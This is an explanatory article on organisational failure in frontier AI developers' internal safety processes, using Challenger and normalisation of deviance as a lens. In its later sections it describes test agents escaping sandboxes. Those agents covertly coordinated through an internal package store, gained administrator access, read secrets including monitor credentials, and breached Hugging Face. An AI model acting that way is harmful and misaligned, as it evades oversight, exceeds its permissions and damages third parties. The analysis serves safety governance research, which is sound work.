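# Organisational failure in AI developers' internal safety processes

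## The internal safety process and what counts as its organisational failure

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each has its own procedures for deciding whether a new model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release. These procedures, which include tests, reviews, approvals, monitoring and incident handling, make up its internal safety process. The process can fail because of dishonesty or a software bug. Its failure is organisational when competent people follow it in good faith and it still fails because of how the company divides work, shares information and assigns authority. Sociologists have studied such failures in spaceflight and heavy industry since the 1970s. They became a pressing concern for AI in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model under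 test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model.

Developers set out their main rules in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that states which model capabilities require which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the nonprofit that first proposed such policies, lists twelve companies with one. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has to strengthen its safeguards or halt. Eight state conditions for halting development. California law now requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework they write themselves, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. However, Stelling,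 Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

### One model's path through OpenAI

OpenAI has published its procedure in some detail, chiefly in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. The company announced a rewrite in August 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from that November, still names the same two reviewing bodies: the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

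Before it has a model to test, OpenAI chooses which dangers to track. A danger qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2025 three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI set two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying them out from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can devise and execute novel attacks on such systems from a broad goal alone. Models at either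 threshold need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

Developers must judge which risks to include and how severe a risk must be to count. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in 2025, while Google DeepMind's framework covered harmful manipulation, according to METR's comparison. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and it includes manipulation. OpenAI therefore has two definitions of serious danger, the stricter of which comes from legislation.

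Under OpenAI's rules of November 2026, a model moves from research to internal deployment (use by OpenAI's own staff) and then to external deployment, and needs a safety review before each move. During research it stays in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, with no live internet access. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI assesses a model partway through development if its own forecasts and threat models suggest that severe danger could arise before release, so the timing of assessment depends partly on what the company expects.

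OpenAI then measures the model's capabilities by running automated tests on a version that almost never refuses a request. The tests have pass marks set in advance, which OpenAI calls "indicative thresholds". Where it wants more evidence, it adds "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. Other evaluations examine behaviour, such as whether the model lies to appease a user or tries to break out of its container. In the 2025 framework, these behavioural evaluations serve mainly as evidence about safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions.

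Staff compile the capability scores into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The scores alone do not determine whether a model has reached a threshold, which OpenAI describes as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. This discretion does not always favour release. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule this out. After an early warning that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI gathered more evidence and, as its *Path to Astra* records, declared on 1 September 2026 that the model was Critical.

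If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the measures against each way the harm could come about, gives evidence that they work, and estimates the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI attaches no number to that phrase. The group also commits to keeping its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which biases it slightly towards asking for less. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposed a more demanding requirement called a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI described this as an aspiration at the time, but by November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

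OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release a model and accepts any remaining risk. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, and may make decisions without the group.

Under the framework, the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the committee, formed in May 2024, oversees major releases and can delay one until its concerns are resolved. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* describes the committee as independent and led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, adds that the terms of OpenAI's corporate restructuring oblige directors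 to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. This is a strong check on paper, but most of the information the committee receives comes through the management whose decisions it reviews.

On release, OpenAI publishes a system card describing the tests and their results, though it may summarise or redact the contents to protect safety or intellectual property. It then watches for incidents, which can come to light through automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Response teams grade an incident's severity, contain it and look for the root cause, and the company works out whether the law requires a report. OpenAI says that it "may also conduct a retrospective if needed", so the step at which the company would learn the most is optional.

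OpenAI sets the rule, runs the test and decides the result. Its framework provides for third-party evaluation when the company deems that a release warrants deeper testing, and then "when available and feasible". There are decent reasons for this, since nobody else has had the models, the staff or the computing power, and an outside examiner would need months to learn what the engineers already know. Other dangerous industries face the same problem, but they separate the roles inside the firm, with internal auditors and risk officers.

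Anthropic and Google DeepMind have broadly similar processes. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that METR surveyed in December 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced, paired each Capability Threshold with a set of Required Safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that its own two reports parallel Anthropic's. Stelling and colleagues found that, of twelve companies, only Anthropic documented in detail a post resembling an executive risk officer. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets some for misalignment itself. In 2025, OpenAI put several related abilities, such as undermining safeguards or deliberately underperforming in tests, into "Research Categories" that have no thresholds.

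### What makes a failure organisational

An internal safety process fails organisationally when it produces the wrong answer, or no answer, because of how the company has arranged work, information and authority. One test is whether equally able and honest people would probably have made the same mistake under the same arrangement.

The definition excludes technical faults, such as a sandbox flaw that no reasonable inspection would have caught. It also excludes individual misconduct, such as an engineer falsifying a result, although a company where one person can do so unnoticed has an organisational problem as well. The hardest case to separate from organisational failure is a sound decision that turned out badly. Safety decisions are made under uncertainty, and a developer that correctly puts a risk at one in a hundred will still see the harm occur in about one in a hundred such decisions.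 It is fair to judge these decisions by what the decision-makers knew and what they could have found out with reasonable effort. What they could have found out matters because the safety process itself determines what anyone finds out.

A gap in knowledge that the whole field shares isn't an organisational failure either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts the field's unsolved problems into missing scientific consensus, conflict with established risk management, and poor implementation of what is already agreed. A developer can't be blamed for lacking a measurement that nobody knows how to make, but it is at fault if its procedure turns that uncertainty into a confident approval.

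The Hugging Face breach shows how these causes mix. The model could get out of its sandbox at least partly because of a technical fault, but that doesn't explain why nobody was watching. In Constantin's account, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Taken alone, this is a forecasting error, and monitoring costs money. The system that OpenAI has since made mandatory for its most capable training runs samples every token the model processes, aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds roughly 20% to the computing bill. But the estimate of the model's ability determined how closely the company watched it, and watching it was one of the main ways to discover that the estimate was wrong. Better forecasters would have made fewer errors, but those errors would have been just as hard to detect. The failure was therefore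 at least partly organisational, although one executive's brief explanation is weak evidence for how the choice came about.

### Stagnation, ossification and capture

Organisational failure in these processes takes three main forms. In **stagnation**, staff write up incidents, but the next model goes through the same steps as the one before. The telltale sign is an error that recurs after an investigation has explained it. After July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt its sandboxes, cut frontier training off from the live internet and extended monitoring to every internal deployment that uses tools. To accuse it of stagnation, a critic would have to point to warnings it did not act on before the breach, or to similar failures after these changes.

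**Ossification** means that the process keeps running but no longer tracks the risk. Reports still arrive on time and reviewers still sign them, but the verdict depends less and less on how dangerous the model is. A company can avoid stagnation and still ossify if its staff improve the tests every month but leave the categories and thresholds unchanged. OpenAI came close to describing this in August 2026, when it said that the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI deserves credit for noticing, but it said so only after the breach.

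A process suffers **capture by its own assumptions** when it can find only the dangers its designers already expected. "Capture" usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it regulates, but here no outside interest is needed. The unmonitored model is one example. Another is OpenAI's criteria for tracking a danger, which require that the danger be measurable, so even a grave threat cannot have a threshold if nobody has built a test for it. OpenAI would reply that a threshold nobody can measure is useless, and that its Research Categories exist to develop the missing tests. That is a fair answer for dangers somebody has already thought of, but it doesn't cover the others. Stelling and colleagues gave most of the twelve companies close to zero for commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their scores rate published promises, not conduct, so a company may look for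 such risks without having pledged to.

### Disclosure and hindsight

Nearly everything outsiders know about these processes comes from what companies chose to disclose and what former employees reported. This creates disclosure bias, because which failures become visible depends on who had a reason to speak. Companies have reasons to keep quiet. Former employees saw only part of the company, and those who left unhappy are more likely to talk. Comparisons between companies can also mislead, because a developer that publishes its incidents can look worse than one that hides them. An admission against a company's own interest, such as OpenAI's about the missing monitoring, deserves more weight than a reassurance.

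Outside investigation only partly solves this. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit examined the Hugging Face breach, and according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for longer work. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months inside the company, but OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes further terms. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused, and OpenAI may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

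The critics have interests too. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. California is also suing the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these claims.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how easy an outcome was to foresee after learning what it was. In April 2025 OpenAI warned that models able to bypass its "sandboxing or monitoring services" could undermine its ability to track every other risk. The warning was part of one entry in a long table, alongside engineered pathogens and runaway self-improvement, and nothing on the page singled it out. It reads like a prediction now because readers know what happened in July 2026.

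Suppose that employees raise 300 concerns in a year that all look equally serious, and one of them precedes a disaster. An investigator who works back from the disaster reads that one concern and finds it clear. The manager at the time had all 300, and acting on every one would have stopped the company's work. This doesn't excuse the manager, because a safety process exists to sort such concerns. But a warning that looks damning in retrospect is weak evidence of failure without a count of the similar warnings that came to nothing, and developers almost never publish that count.

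## Normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. NASA's engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging these seals. The shuttle had kept flying because of what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the **normalisation of deviance**, in which people in an organisation gradually come to accept departures from a safety standard because earlier departures caused no disaster.

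In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan recounts that she chose Challenger as a case of misconduct because the official investigation had reported broken rules. When she examined the three most controversial violations, she found that NASA's staff had followed the rules each time. For instance, a manager had repeatedly "waived" a constraint on launching. At NASA a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra engineering review, but the investigators thought he had ignored the constraint and were angry. The engineer Roger Boisjoly's 1985 memo warned of "catastrophe", which reads like an alarm but was an official category in NASA's ranking of possible failures. More than 700 shuttle parts had the same ranking as the boosters.

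### How the O-ring damage became acceptable

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, and the designers expected that hot gas would never touch either. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem back to a test in 1977. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had calculated that the joint would close under pressure, but in the test it opened by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch. Thiokol doubted that this mattered much. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wrote that making no change to the design was "unacceptable", and Vaughan found that Ray later joined a team that made changes he had suggested.

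In November 1981, the second shuttle flight came back with a primary O-ring eroded 0.053 inches deep, the worst damage ever found on a primary ring in that type of joint. NASA did not report it at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982, the agency accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle, but it kept flying. After a backup ring eroded in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it before each of that year's remaining flights.

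The commissioners concluded that NASA and Thiokol had responded to the damage by increasing the amount they considered "acceptable". Vaughan showed how careful people could do this. She found the same sequence of decisions before launch after launch:

1. Engineers inspect the boosters after a flight and find an anomaly.
2. They officially record it as a possible danger.
3. They analyse its cause and how much damage the joint can tolerate.
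4. They officially classify it as an "acceptable risk", within a numerical limit.
5. The shuttle flies again and returns safely, and the limit becomes the standard for judging the next anomaly.

The engineers' mistake was to compare new damage with the damage they had last accepted, rather than with the original design, which treated any damage as a fault. Each change to the standard was small and well documented, but nobody measured the total change since 1977.

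The evidence also arrived in a misleading order. Engineers would repair the damage from one flight, and several undamaged flights would then suggest that the repair had worked. Some damage had causes so unusual that engineers didn't expect them to recur. Once damage became frequent, it looked like normal operation. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, adds that people find a decision harder to reverse once colleagues know about it and it has turned out well. Newcomers who object learn that "this is the way we do it here".

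Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, accused NASA of playing "Russian roulette" by flying with eroded seals because it had got away with doing so before. Vaughan disagrees. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, also appeared in the paperwork for other shuttle components, because NASA required engineers to assess whatever risk remained after they had done everything they could. She argues convincingly that nobody thought they were gambling. But Feynman was also criticising the reasoning, and her own account supports him on that, because the engineers did treat each safe return as evidence about the next flight.

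### The night before the launch

*NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, describes a telephone conference between 34 people in three locations on the evening of 27 January 1986 about a forecast of 22°F (−5.5°C). Thiokol's engineers suspected that cold stopped the O-rings from sealing properly, and the company recommended against launching, which it had never done before. NASA's managers challenged the evidence because Thiokol had previously used the same data to support launches, and because gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol asked for a break, during which its senior managers reversed the recommendation without seeking their engineers' agreement.

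A launch review is supposed to establish that the shuttle is safe to fly, but after years of accepted damage, anyone who wanted to stop flying had to prove that it was unsafe. The boosters' chief engineer told Vaughan that, to justify a redesign, you had to "show you've got a technical issue that is unsafe to fly". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers.

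Better data existed. The Los Angeles Times (1986) printed findings that O-rings had shown heat damage on only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above, but on every colder launch. The statistician Edward Tufte has argued that presenting the full record would probably have changed the decision to launch, although Aerossurance notes that it is unclear how much of the record anyone had in one place. Challenger launched at 36°F, 15 degrees colder than any earlier flight. Under the original burden of proof, the lack of evidence about such temperatures would have been reason enough to wait, even without the full record.

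### Calculation, drift and migration

Vaughan's account competes with a more familiar one, in which managers are "amoral calculators" who know that a practice is dangerous, weigh the danger against the benefit and go ahead. Her best evidence against it is that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the assessments that approved earlier launches. NASA didn't tell the commission about the telephone conference, and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's most senior representative at the launch site, later described untruthful conduct at both organisations, but hiding a decision after a disaster is poor evidence of having knowingly risked one. The distinction matters because normalisation can continue after the people involved have left, so dismissing them may not fix it. After Challenger, the managers responsible moved to other posts or retired early, and NASA lost the shuttle Columbia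 in 2003 after a similar series of decisions.

Vaughan's concept is easy to confuse with **practical drift**, which Scott Snook described in his study of how American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994. In practical drift, people gradually depart from written procedure for sensible local reasons, and nobody formally approves the change. People at NASA followed the procedure while the standard behind it changed. An auditor who compared practice with procedure could catch practical drift, but would probably have found no problem at NASA.

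The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a more general **migration towards the boundary of safe operation**. Pressure to save money and effort pushes work towards that boundary, and people may not know where it lies until they cross it. This can happen without a warning sign or a decision to accept one, whereas in the normalisation of deviance the organisation notices the warning, studies it and approves carrying on.

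Writers on AI often use Vaughan's term more loosely. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who applies it to companies that trust the unreliable output of language models. Rehberger is particularly worried about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model reads. Companies let models take consequential actions with less and less human oversight because "it worked last time". NASA made the same bad inference, but companies can make it without anyone having examined an anomaly and approved it. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when the threat is an attacker rather than a worn part, because the attacker may not have tried yet.

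### How little a clean record proves

Suppose every flight has the same probability *p* of disaster, independently of the others. The probability of *n* flights without a disaster is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

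The shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger disaster without losing a crew. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/24, or 12.5%, on the failure rate, and the exact calculation gives 11.7%. NASA's record therefore could not exclude a failure rate of about one flight in eight. The true rate could have been much lower and still alarming. At a loss rate of one flight in 25, the shuttle would have had a 38% chance of completing 24 flights safely. To bring the bound down to one in 1,000, NASA would have needed about 3,000 flights without a disaster.

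Even these figures are too optimistic, because they are valid only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones, and Challenger's last launch was in far colder weather. They are also based on counting a flight that returned with burnt seals as a success, which leaves out the most useful evidence NASA had.

AI developers can infer even less from their past releases. If a company had released the same model ten times without a catastrophe, the exact upper bound on the risk of catastrophe would be 26% per release. But each new model is a different system, with different training, abilities and often different tools. On the day of its release, it has had no trials in public use, so the rule of three gives no bound.

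A developer could argue that each task should count as a trial, since people may use a model millions of times. Three million tasks without a given failure would put the upper bound on its rate at one in a million. That is good evidence about faults that occur at a steady rate in ordinary use and that somebody would notice, but much weaker evidence about failures that need rare circumstances or a kind of access the model has never had. The trials also aren't fully independent, because every copy of a model shares the same weaknesses.

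A developer can reasonably carry over some confidence from one model to the next if it uses similar training methods and safeguards. However, new models are usually more capable, which can create new ways to fail and make a failure more damaging. A developer that relies on its previous models' record is extrapolating beyond its experience, as NASA did when it launched Challenger at a lower temperature than any previous shuttle launch.

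### Do AI developers show the same pattern?

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's theory to frontier developers, and believe theirs is the first sustained attempt to do so. They identify four mechanisms behind normalised deviance: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy (the way division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from those who need it) and the erosion of independent oversight. Their examples are Challenger, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They argue that AI developers show all four mechanisms together, and that these companies are young and their systems harder to inspect than Challenger's rocket joints. Such a company could complete every safety procedure while its risk of disaster grows.

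Hardly anyone disputes that developers are under production pressure, but Barkett and colleagues also claim that the burden of proof has already reversed, as it did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier, before any developer had a frontier safety framework, so they can't show how companies make decisions under one. OpenAI's practice is also some evidence against the claim. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule this out, which puts the burden on those who say the model is safe, at least at that stage of the process.

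False assurance is plausible but harder to demonstrate. Barkett and colleagues argue that each generation of models released without catastrophe makes caution seem less necessary for the next, and that the Hugging Face breach means the concern is "no longer hypothetical". The breach shows that containment failed, but not that OpenAI had relaxed because earlier tests went well. An ordinary forecasting error would also explain the missing monitoring. Establishing false assurance would require evidence that reviewers cited uneventful releases as a reason to approve a new one.

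Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who left their companies saying that products had taken priority as evidence of structural secrecy. These departures are better evidence of production pressure, because if leaders heard a concern and overruled it, the information did reach them. Stronger evidence of structural secrecy is that OpenAI staff noticed problems in late May 2026, weeks before the breach, but did not get an adequate response.

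Weak independent oversight is the best supported of the four, but "erosion" describes aviation better than AI. American aviation had an established regulator that came to rely on Boeing's employees for much of its certification work, whereas AI developers have certified themselves from the start. California's law and the assessors OpenAI engaged in November 2026 have increased outside scrutiny, though not enough.

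The conditions for normalisation of deviance are at least partly present, but this doesn't mean that deviance has become normal. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, and they take this as a sign that the dynamics are general. If every dangerous industry has them, though, their presence does little to predict which company will have a disaster. All three historical cases ended in failure, so they can't show how often the dynamics lead to failure, as Barkett and colleagues accept. Three Mile Island may also be a different phenomenon. Its operators dealt with routine faults through informal workarounds that they did not systematically report, which is closer to Snook's practical drift.

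The word "deviance" is also difficult to apply to AI, which has few clear standards to depart from. NASA had one, since hot gas was not supposed to reach the O-rings. Barkett and colleagues think the lack of standards makes matters worse, because practices that a mature industry would reject become the norm. That may be true, but it describes a failure to set a safe standard rather than a departure from one, and the remedy is to write a standard. Vaughan's theory applies most clearly when a developer releases a model that does something the developer had already said a model should not do.

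Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof" and that the same evidence also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They also concede that AI developers are much more aware of such risks than NASA or Boeing were, but argue that awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same.

### What record of decisions would show it

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examines 18 incidents of AI systems breaking rules, including cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. It finds several features familiar from earlier disasters, such as unheeded warnings and safeguards that failed together. It nevertheless calls the normalisation of deviance a hypothesis, because one episode per organisation cannot show that an organisation repeatedly accepted deviance, and no available record of decisions is long enough to test the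 hypothesis.

The objection is sound, although one episode can contain several decisions. OpenAI continued its evaluations after the late-May warning and resumed them after a partial repair in July. These decisions could count as repeated acceptance in Vaughan's sense, but only if somebody with authority examined the anomaly and judged it tolerable. If the warning never received a proper review, the failure was of a different kind. Because of disclosure bias, the lack of a longer public history doesn't show that the companies are free of the problem.

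Anthropic provides a small example of the opposite process. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models under test had reached real outside systems. It attributed this mainly to faults in the test set-up, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing this. If Anthropic had been normalising the behaviour, it would probably have used its first explanation to accept the next incident, but it reopened the question within weeks. Like a single failure, a single reversal is not conclusive, and this one was made under public scrutiny.

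A convincing record of the normalisation of deviance would follow one anomaly through several models. Suppose a developer writes down, before testing, that its model should never switch off its own monitoring. The first model switches it off in one test run in 10,000, and reviewers accept this because the test was artificial. The second does so in one run in 2,000, and they accept it because the first model caused no trouble. The third does so in one run in 500, and they compare it only with the second. The record would need to include the original expectation, each measured result, each signed decision and, most importantly, the reasons given.

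A company can have good reason to relax a safety limit, because engineers sometimes learn that an anomaly is harmless. A record of relaxed limits would therefore need to include the reason for each change. It would show learning if new experiments justified each one, and normalisation if the only new fact was that nothing had gone wrong. The record would also have to include the anomalies that led the company to delay or cancel a release, since a selection of approvals would make any developer look reckless.

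Barkett and colleagues propose a test that outsiders could run now, which is to code successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and compare the changes with outside events. Learning should lead to changes after new safety information, and normalisation to looser rules after competitors' moves. The test is worth running but has two weaknesses. Frontier developers release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a rival's launch. And at NASA, normalisation happened in engineering judgements made under the rules, so a developer's published framework could stay the same while its reviewers accepted more and more risk.

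Vaughan could trace those judgements because the presidential commission had the power to obtain NASA's documents. She worked from more than 122,000 pages and the transcripts of 160 official interviews, and obtained the risk assessments for every launch through a freedom of information request. Private AI companies are not subject to such requests, and they publish results in their system cards without the internal arguments over whether to accept them. An assessor could begin with far fewer documents than Vaughan had. The review papers for one recurring anomaly across four or five models would be enough to see whether the limit of what was accepted had moved, and why.

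## Warnings that do not reach the people who can act

Deviance becomes normal when people with authority examine an anomaly and accept it, but sometimes the warning never reaches them. The commission that investigated Challenger found that the officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against it. The NASA managers who had argued with Thiokol's engineers the night before considered the question settled at their own level. In Vaughan's account, NASA's reporting rules did not require them to tell their superiors about a resolved disagreement.

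### How organisations lose bad news

Vaughan called this **structural secrecy** because it results from how an organisation divides work and passes on reports, without anyone having to hide anything. Specialists see only their own part of the work. Each level of management shortens the reports it sends up, and doubts are easily lost. A manager can also receive every document and still miss a point that only a specialist would see. No large organisation can get rid of structural secrecy entirely, because the people at the top cannot read everything and someone has to decide what to leave out.

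In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into accidents, including the collapse of a coal-waste tip onto the Welsh village of Aberfan in 1966, which killed 144 people. He found that each disaster had an **incubation period**, during which events that contradicted the organisation's beliefs about danger accumulated without anyone recognising what they meant. The period ends with an event that nobody can explain away. One thing that prolongs it is what Turner called a decoy, a well-defined problem that the organisation handles competently while a vaguer and more dangerous one continues.

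Ron Westrum, an American sociologist, classed organisations by how they treat bad news. In a **pathological** organisation, people hide bad news and leaders punish whoever brings it. A **bureaucratic** organisation tolerates the messenger, but each department looks after its own area, so the news may not leave the department that received it. In a **generative** organisation, leaders look for bad news, train staff to report it and reward people who carry it between departments. Westrum also ranked organisations' responses to an anomaly. The worst is to silence the person who found it. A "local fix" repairs the one case that was found, a "global fix" repairs the same fault wherever it exists, and the best response is to inquire into the cause.

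A warning can fail to produce action in three ways. Nobody notices the danger, or someone notices but doesn't tell anyone who could act, or the message arrives and the recipient puts it in the wrong category. In the last case the response may be entirely sensible for the category and wrong for the danger. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A company whose staff misclassify alerts will gain little from more sensors, which would mostly give the staff more alerts to misclassify. (A leader who understands a warning and overrules it is a different problem, which concerns authority.)

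### OpenAI's decisions before the breach

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. Nearly everything known about the decisions OpenAI's staff made comes from these two documents, because the outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research covered the models' behaviour.

The agents that committed the breach were copies of a model that used software tools to carry out tasks. OpenAI kept them in sandboxes during training and testing, but let them fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Others found such notes, added their own, and used the store as a message board, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between these agents.

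By 26 May agents were also using the store to reach the internet. Around that time, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say how it interpreted what it saw. Whoever was running the experiment could presumably have stopped it. The leaders who handled the next serious incident did not know about the message board, so it looks as if someone noticed the problem and did not pass it on. The team may also have misclassified the behaviour as an ordinary bug.

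On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They worked out that agents were using the store as a message board and a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop.

These responders knew the most important facts two weeks before the breach, and their advice was the best chance to prevent it. They probably mistook the scanning for part of a hacking test once they knew that it came from one. The same activity by a human intruder would presumably have led to a shutdown. The other two failures also occurred. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the previous day, which OpenAI's responders discovered only on 5 July, and the news of the message board did not reach the leaders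 responsible for incident response.

Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use of the store made it crash. An alert followed the next day, and this time responders found the unauthorised administrator access. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. They also rebuilt the store, which erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

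The leaders in charge of the response could have kept the evaluations switched off. But the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to them, even though colleagues had seen the board in use nearly six weeks earlier. This is structural secrecy in Vaughan's sense. The broken server was a good example of Turner's decoy because it was a clear problem with a clear solution. The security team solved it quickly with what Westrum would call a local fix.

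The missing information mattered because, while the message board existed, OpenAI had trained the model that later drove the breach. Its investigators found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs behind that model. Rebuilding the server could not remove something the model had learned. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and had a new message board the same day. If the leaders had known about the first board, they would have had a reason to examine the model as well as the server, although they might still have restarted the tests.

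An earlier article in Fortune (2026), reporting on a talk by OpenAI executives at the start of August, gave a different account. It said the company discovered the agents' messages in early July and removed their ability to post. If so, OpenAI knew about the board when it restarted the evaluations, and its mistake was to underestimate the significance of what it knew. The later report is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and distinguishes the responders from their leaders. The two accounts can also be reconciled by reading "OpenAI" as the employees who knew about the messages.

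From 11 to 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face's security system combined the first signals into a recognisable attack but, as Lemieux and Abouzeid record, did not rate the alert as critical, so it never paged the on-call team. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

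At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials connected to the store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors. The warning reached people who could act, but they acted more slowly than the agents. On 20 July the responders matched stolen credentials with Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

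Lemieux and Abouzeid count the seven weeks from the first note to the crash as an incubation period. It makes more sense to extend the period to 19 July, for a total of 68 days, because Turner's incubation period ends when an event forces people to revise their beliefs. The crash did not do that. OpenAI treated it as a security fault in one service and carried on.

### What better monitoring would have changed

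OpenAI already had software that reads a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and flags signs of misconduct. The software covered many of the company's main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team "more than a day" before the agents got into Hugging Face.

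There are two reasons to be careful with that estimate. First, OpenAI is describing the system it had in late August, after weeks of studying this incident, not the one it could have switched on in July. Second, an alarm is useful only if the person who receives it is prepared to stop the run. The on-call staff received an alarm on 27 June, understood much of it and let the run continue.

Even at face value, the gain is small compared with the warning OpenAI's staff already had. A team had seen forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the breach, and responders had identified the message board two weeks before it. A day's warning would have been enough to stop the agents, so the monitoring was worth having. But OpenAI lost much more time because of how its employees handled what they had seen themselves.

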